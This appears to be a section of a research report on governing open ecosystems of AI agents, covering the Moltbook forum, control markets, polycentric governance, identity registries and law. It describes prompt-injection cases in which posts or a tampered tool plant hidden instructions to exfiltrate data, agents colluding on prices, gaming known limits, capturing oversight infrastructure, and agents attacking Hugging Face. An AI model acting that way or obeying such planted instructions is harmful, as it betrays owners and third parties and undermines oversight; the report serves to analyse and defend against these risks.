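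The agents mostly meet the criteria for a system of systems. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), they work elsewhere as personal assistants or programming tools and post on Moltbook at their discretion, so they have operational independence. Accounts that exist only to post spam lack it. The agents' owners configure and run them separately. Together, the agents resemble a virtual system of systems, but the forum itself is an ordinary system with one owner.

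That owner has considerable power over what happens on the site and hardly any over the agents elsewhere.

| Who | Could see | Could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook's operator | All posts, votes and private messages | Any account, or the whole site |
| An agent's owner | That agent's instructions and, by checking, its actions | That agent |
| The supplier of a model | Requests to its own models | Access to those models |
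| OpenClaw's maintainers | The software's code | Faults in later versions, for owners who update |
| Researchers and the public | Public posts | Nothing |

Nobody could see both the posts and their effects. Even the operator's view was less complete in practice than the table suggests, because Schlicht had left the daily work to his own agent. Mediafax's *Moltbook*, citing an NBC News interview, quotes him as saying that the agent looked at all new posts, welcomed users and deleted spam, and that he did none of this himself. Outsiders can also lose access to data. ClawHub's public change history and the text of its comments, both sources for *After the Party*, became unavailable while the research was under way.

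Suppose a stranger's post persuades an agent to forward its owner's customer list. The operator can delete the post but cannot tell which agents acted on it. The owner may find the forwarded email but not the post that prompted it, and cannot warn the other owners. The model's supplier receives the request without knowing whether the owner approved it. The customers, who suffer most of the harm, have no connection with Moltbook. The operator, owner and supplier could each reduce the risk, but none of them can prevent the harm across all the agents. Reid and colleagues make the same point about open environments in general, where the controls move beyond the reach of the organisation that deploys an agent.

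Moltbook's operator can shut down the forum, a power nobody has over the Internet's routing system. But nobody can stop all the agents, which would keep running on their owners' computers with the same skills and access and could meet somewhere else.

### Emergence or imitation

Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning the point when AI begins to improve beyond human control. The computer scientist Simon Willison thought the agents were replaying science fiction from their training data and called the content "complete slop". Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, was amazed at first but later called the site "a dumpster fire".

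The data favour Willison's view that the agents had not formed a society. The most alarming posts have doubtful origins, most exchanges ended after a reply or two, and activity collapsed once the novelty had passed. The best evidence on the other side comes from Feng and colleagues, who found that agents adjusted to votes and local habits, but this falls well short of making common plans.

Agents that only imitate science fiction can still make the network unsafe, because they can take actions such as sending email. An instruction does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote it. The exposed keys and the prompt injections would have been dangerous even if all the other posts had been nonsense.

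*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that agents on Moltbook had little to coordinate about, so their lack of coordination there does not show that agents cannot coordinate. The paper contrasts the forum with two incidents in 2026 in which agents had a hard task and a real stake in the result, and together reached milestones that no single agent could. But a worthwhile task is not enough. In Silo-Bench, a test that agents can pass only by combining what each of them knows, agents communicated actively over more than 1,600 runs, but their communication did not produce correct joint answers, and groups of fifty or more never succeeded on the hardest tasks. Unlike the agents on Moltbook, agents that trade or work for their owners will have a shared task.

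## One authority or many: proposals for governing open agent ecosystems

Closing Moltbook would not stop the agents that use it. Some researchers propose bringing agents into a controlled market whose operator could see and stop what they do there. Others propose keeping several authorities, which would agree on common rules, records and penalties.

What either plan can achieve depends on how much governance the agents' owners already share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of shared governance in the framework that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources released in August 2026 as the first publication of the country's AI Safety Institute. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under a common framework, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a platform. In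 open environments, common rules exist only where owners adopt them voluntarily.

A company can change tier without meaning to. If a customer's agent starts using an insurer's help desk, the insurer no longer governs every agent in the exchange.

### One compromised tool in three tiers

Suppose many agents use the same currency conversion tool. An attacker alters it so that it still returns correct prices but adds a hidden instruction to send a copy of the agent's working text to an outside address. Some agents follow the instruction. Others summarise the tool's reply for a partner's agent and pass the instruction on in the summary. Reid and colleagues give the example of a similar attack in which firms that have never dealt with one another run the same instruction within hours.

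| Task | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The organisation approves every tool and limits what its agents may send out | The platform admits only signed and approved tools, and each firm limits its own agents | Publishers may sign tools and registries may check them, but each firm can rely only on its own limits |
| Detect | The organisation compares the logs of all its agents | The platform looks for the same odd behaviour across firms, if they share their data | Each firm sees a small oddity of its own, and nobody has the job of comparing them |
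| Repair | The organisation removes the tool and resets its agents | The platform blocks the tool for all members, and each firm resets its own agents | A registry can withdraw its copy, but other copies may stay in use |
| Investigate | The organisation reads its own records | Members join their records through a common identity system | Investigators depend on volunteers, whose records may not match |

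The organisation in the first column may still lose data, but it needs nobody's permission to act. Federated firms can do almost as well if they prepare. Each firm signs the records of its agents' actions, which commits it to their accuracy but does not prove them true. Firms can also tag all data with its origin, so that an investigator can trace the instruction back through the summaries to the tool. They need a contract or a court to recall data that has reached another firm, and both are slow.

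Reid and colleagues advise firms in open environments to treat every message and tool result as untrusted. A firm can go further and restrict its agent to a narrow job, such as answering questions from a product catalogue. The restriction protects the firm without anyone else's cooperation, but it gives up much of what makes general-purpose agents useful.

### A market with a gatekeeper

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade. People may design such an economy, or it may arise by itself. The more permeable its boundary with the human economy, the more easily trouble can spread between the two. The researchers expect a highly permeable economy to arise by itself unless someone intervenes, with the risk that a crash among agents like the 2010 flash crash would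 spread to ordinary business.

Three months later, most of the same researchers proposed detailed controls in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They were concerned that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of narrower agents that hire one another, which no developer would have tested as a whole. This is a hypothesis, but the case for their controls does not depend on it, since agents can collude or spread errors without general intelligence.

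A manufacturer's purchasing agent would go through roughly these steps in their market:

1. Testers certify that the agent resists manipulation and that authorised people can stop it.
2. A central directory links the agent's cryptographic identity to its verified legal owner. Any agents it creates have the same owner.
3. The agent registers a role, such as buyer, and the market gives it only the tools and data for that role.
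4. While it trades, gateways control what it can exchange with the outside world, and people approve consequential actions. A ledger records what it does, with each entry linked to the last so that tampering shows.
5. Before a high-stakes task, the agent deposits a bond, which it loses if an independent overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
6. If trading becomes abnormal, the market raises fees, slows particular agents or, at worst, pauses all non-essential activity, much as stock exchanges halt trading.

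The bond needed to deter cheating depends on how often the overseer detects it. If an agent could gain €5,000 by cheating and the overseer caught one cheat in five, the average gain from cheating with a bond of S euros would be 5,000 − 0.2S, which is negative only if S is above €25,000. If the overseer caught half of all cheats, a bond above €10,000 would be enough. Large bonds keep small suppliers out and make the overseer's mistakes expensive. If it wrongly seized one €25,000 bond in every thousand honest tasks, honest suppliers would lose an average of €25 per task. The overseer's error rate matters a great deal because the proposed overseer is itself an AI system.

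The researchers also want prices to reflect the harm agents do to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of its entries makes searching worse for everyone, so it would pay a higher fee than one that adds something new. Safety checks take money and time, which puts careful agents at a disadvantage. Certificates might make up for this if buyers will pay more for a certified agent, though the researchers admit that costs and risks are often hard to estimate beforehand.

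People could not review all the trading between agents as it happens. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes automated monitors that would enforce basic rules and pass suspicious cases to an automated adjudicator, which could freeze an account while it gathers evidence. Human experts would receive only the novel, complex or high-stakes cases.

### Failure, capture and ignorance at the centre

A central operator is a single point of failure. The DeepMind researchers rely on several layers of defence that should fail for different reasons, but a shared directory weakens that protection. Suppose four layers each miss one attack in ten. If they fail independently, all four miss the same attack one time in 10,000. If all four trust the same directory, and attackers control it in one attack out of a hundred, at least 1 per cent of attacks get through, about a hundred times as many. Separate bodies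 could run the directory, the monitoring and the penalties, but the market would then no longer have a single authority.

Capture is harder to prevent. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the market's infrastructure and disable its safeguards or use them as weapons. They want several independent overseers with the power to investigate and intervene, and limits on how much power any group of agents may accumulate. They leave open how to keep the overseers accountable. A more ordinary danger is that an operator that sold its own agents could favour them or study its rivals' bids, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

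An operator also lacks knowledge, since it can see an order for 4,000 bolts but not whether the factory needs them. *Virtual Agent Economies* acknowledges similar criticism of governments that steer markets towards large public goals, including that they overlook the failures of centralised decisions and undervalue local initiatives. The operator can avoid much of this problem by limiting volumes and permissions instead of judging each deal. But agents may learn to stay just under a known limit, so the researchers would keep the triggers hidden and change them. Hidden triggers make capture harder to detect, because a supplier that loses its account cannot check whether the operator applied the same limit to everyone.

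The operator controls only what happens inside the market. The Army's lead integrator had the same difficulty with programmes outside its contract, but an agent's owner can also choose to leave. If the market's rules raise costs, two firms can have their agents trade by ordinary messages instead. Permeability therefore depends on everyone's choices, not just the operator's. The researchers mention laws that would ban transactions with unregistered agents. Such a ban might keep firms in the market, but it would also make a captured operator much more dangerous, because its members could no longer leave.

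### The Ostroms and shared resources

Polycentric governance means rule by several overlapping centres of decision, none of which has final authority over all the others. In 1961 the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, used the idea to defend American metropolitan areas, where many local governments ran services side by side, against reformers who wanted to merge those governments. The three argued that separate governments could work as a coherent system if they took account of one another through competition and contracts, and had somewhere to settle their conflicts.

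Elinor Ostrom, his wife and colleague, studied common-pool resources such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation water. It is costly to keep people from using such a resource, and whatever one person takes leaves less for the rest. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that users would ruin it unless someone restricted their access. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ostrom found that communities with defined membership and rules of their own often managed such resources, in many cases for centuries. She identified eight design principles that lasting institutions tended to share, which *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists. Applied to firms that share a registry of tools for agents, they might work like this:

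| Ostrom's principle | In a shared tool registry |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only identified owners may publish tools, and each answers for all its agents |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Payment tools need stricter checks than weather tools |
| Users can help to change the rules | Firms that publish tools and firms that use them both have votes |
| Monitors answer to the users | Members appoint the monitors and can replace them |
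| Graduated penalties | A warning comes first, then restricted access, a lost deposit and exclusion |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | An arbitrator can restore a wrongly blocked tool within a day |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | The law allows members to share records of attacks |
| Nested bodies | Each firm manages its agents, the registry manages its members, and a federation of registries handles wider attacks |

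Graduated penalties need an adjustment for agents. A first breach may come from a faulty model update, so expelling the owner for it would be too harsh. But an agent can send thousands of harmful messages before its owner reads a warning. The registry could suspend the agent at once and decide the owner's penalty later. The owner has to bear the penalty because fear of losing money or standing does not restrain an agent.

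Nested bodies would answer the objection about knowledge better than a single operator can. A payment registry could judge a suspicious payment tool without understanding bolts, and would ask the federation for help only if the tool had spread.

The evidence that users can govern themselves comes mostly from people. *AgentCity* (2026) cites laboratory experiments by Ostrom and colleagues in which people shared a common-pool resource. Their efficiency was 37 per cent when they could not communicate, and 97 to 100 per cent when they could talk repeatedly and set their own penalties. Language models have done poorly in a similar setting. Reid and colleagues report a simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which models harvested a renewable resource, such as fish. With neutral instructions, the models usually depleted it quickly even though a sustainable strategy was available. The settings differ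 too much for a direct comparison, but the simulation gives owners a reason to set limits themselves rather than expect their agents to work them out.

*AgentCity* points out that earlier systems for governing groups of agents assumed one owner who could impose the rules. It proposes a constitution for agents with different owners that separates powers, which software contracts and the human owners would enforce. But such a constitution binds only the owners who accept it.

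The principles are incomplete even in theory. *Governance by Design* (2026) compares them with the sociologist Talcott Parsons's scheme of sixteen functions that a society has to perform. They match eight of the sixteen, but none of those concerned with maintaining shared values. Villagers who share a canal usually have customs in common already, but the owners of agents that meet online may have none.

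Ostrom's principles also assume that cooperation benefits members without harming others. This is true of a shared computing quota or database. But sellers whose agents keep prices high benefit from cooperating at their customers' expense. A body made up only of sellers could satisfy most of the eight principles and still be a cartel. To prevent this, the people counted as affected by the rules would have to include customers, who are numerous, scattered and hard to organise.

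### Identities and registries

Every proposal so far requires a way to tell whose agent is acting. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a central directory of identities. *Virtual Agent Economies* instead proposes decentralised identifiers, which owners control without a central authority. Each identifier leads to a file with the agent's public keys, sign-in methods and addresses. The agent proves that the identifier belongs to it by signing messages with the matching private key. An owner can keep the same identifier on several platforms, which makes it easier to leave a bad operator.

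An identifier alone gives no reason to trust its owner, so the researchers propose adding verifiable credentials, which are statements signed by a third party. A marketplace might certify that a sales agent has completed 200 orders. The agent keeps the credential and shows it to new buyers, who check the signature. A buyer can then rely on the credential without knowing the seller, as long as it knows and trusts the marketplace.

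Reid and colleagues consider this technology mature but find no widely trusted issuer for agents. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. Platforms can certify the agents they host, but they have little reason to certify agents that people run for themselves. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on AI agent standards that includes agent identity. Private firms adopt NIST's standards voluntarily, so the agency could help standardize the form of a credential without ensuring that anyone issues or checks it.

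Cancelling a credential is also difficult when its issuer cannot reach everyone who might rely on it. The usual solution is to issue credentials that expire quickly. If a million agents hold credentials that last 30 days, the issuer renews about 33,000 a day, and a credential it decides to cancel remains usable for 15 days on average. Credentials that last one day cut this to 12 hours, but the issuer then has to renew a million a day, and an agent that runs for months stops working whenever a renewal fails.

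Registries also have to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party pretends to be many. An agent with four identities can use three of them to praise the fourth, and a buyer who checks its reputation will see three satisfied customers. If the registry links each identity to a verified owner, the buyer can count owners instead of agents and ignore the praise. This would work against people who register many agents under their own names, as some did on Moltbook, but less well against a fraudster who can set up ten companies. Another weakness of reputation scores is that language models that pass on gossip tend to give praise more weight than criticism. Reid and colleagues knew of no working system that solved both problems.

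Privacy limits how much an identity should reveal. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes cryptographic proofs that let an agent show it can afford a purchase without revealing its budget. It also calls for making separate transactions hard to link, so that nobody can track a user. But investigators need to link transactions to trace a harmful instruction. A registry could keep the links secret and release them only under a court order, though somebody would have to keep them secure.

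The contents of registries need checking too. Reid and colleagues cite a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the share of MCP tools showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. Human reviewers are unlikely to keep up if agents continue to write tools at this pace, and automated reviewers may share the blind spots of the models that wrote the tools.

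### Gaps, free riders and slow halts

Registered identities do little to identify agents that enter a system without permission. AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Identifying the probable owner therefore took nine days from the start of the attack, even though OpenAI is one of the best-known companies in the field.

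Some harm has no single responsible owner even when every agent is known. Two agents may push up a price by reacting to each other, or hundreds may exhaust a shared service even though each uses it reasonably. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which holds a firm liable as a whole so that victims need not find the employee at fault. But a group of agents owned by strangers has no firm to hold liable and no common assets. The researchers also propose insurance, which could pay victims without settling who was to blame. Insurers could refuse to cover agents that lack basic controls, but insurance would cover only the agents whose owners had bought it.

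Having several authorities also encourages free riding. Suppose a hundred firms use the same tool and one of them discovers that it leaks data. A public report would cost that firm €20,000 in staff time and embarrassment and save each of the others €1,000. The other firms would gain €99,000 in total, but the reporting firm would gain nothing because it already knows about the leak. Reid and colleagues find that public incident databases mostly contain harms that became public anyway, while companies keep quiet about the subtler failures they discover internally.

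A registry can make reporting a condition of membership, share reports without naming the firm, or pay for them out of members' fees. Voluntary routing norms show that many network operators, though not all, will accept some burden for the common good. Strangers on the open internet aren't members, so none of these measures applies to them.

Stopping an attack that has spread to several registries may be the slowest part of a polycentric response. No single operator can halt the attack, and Reid and colleagues note that an operator who triggered a wide halt might have no legal protection against firms whose business it interrupted. Registries could agree beforehand that any of them may block a tool everywhere for 24 hours while the others examine it. But if each year ten registries raised one false alarm each, members would face ten needless interruptions. Requiring two registries to agree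 would prevent most of these but delay the response to a real attack. A central operator could act faster, but its mistakes would also affect everyone at once.

Which approach is better depends on the task. A single authority with narrow emergency powers is better suited to halting a spreading attack, while bodies close to the users are better suited to judging tools and settling disputes. A common identity format would let both approaches work, and is the most useful thing for owners to agree on first. Reid and colleagues expect such infrastructure to be much cheaper to build now than once many agents are working without it.

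### Where the law places duties

Laws and agreements in 2026 place duties mainly on the companies that develop or deploy AI.

| Instrument | Who has duties | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | Providers and deployers, with the heaviest duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Each company's own systems |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models | Each developer's own models |
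| White House accord, September 2026 | Six technology companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The two governments | A channel for communicating about AI incidents |

None of these requires a manufacturer and its supplier to test their agents together or keep records that investigators can combine. Official guidance has a similar focus. Reid and colleagues list 2026 publications from Singapore's media and technology regulator and from the Australian Signals Directorate and its international partners as guidance for organisations that govern their own agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, based on a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, concludes that current frameworks are not equipped for the risks that arise when systems from different developers and operators interact.

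Duties on individual companies still help. An audit might show, for example, that a developer cannot stop its agents, which endangers everyone those agents deal with. But such an audit would not reveal a price spiral between two agents that each work as intended.

General law covers some interactions between agents. Contract law lets two firms assign responsibility for a failed order. Competition law prohibits agreements between rivals to fix prices, whether people or software carry them out. But a violation usually requires some agreement or coordination, and the pricing agents in the experiments reached high prices just by observing one another. Reid and colleagues leave the application of existing law to lawyers and regulators.

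Legislators could regulate the interaction between agents directly, without creating a central operator. European aviation law includes a duty to assess changes jointly, and legislators could apply the same duty to firms whose agents trade regularly under a contract, since these firms know each other and can exchange test results. For agents with no prior relationship, the law would first have to ensure that each one has an owner whom the other side can find.
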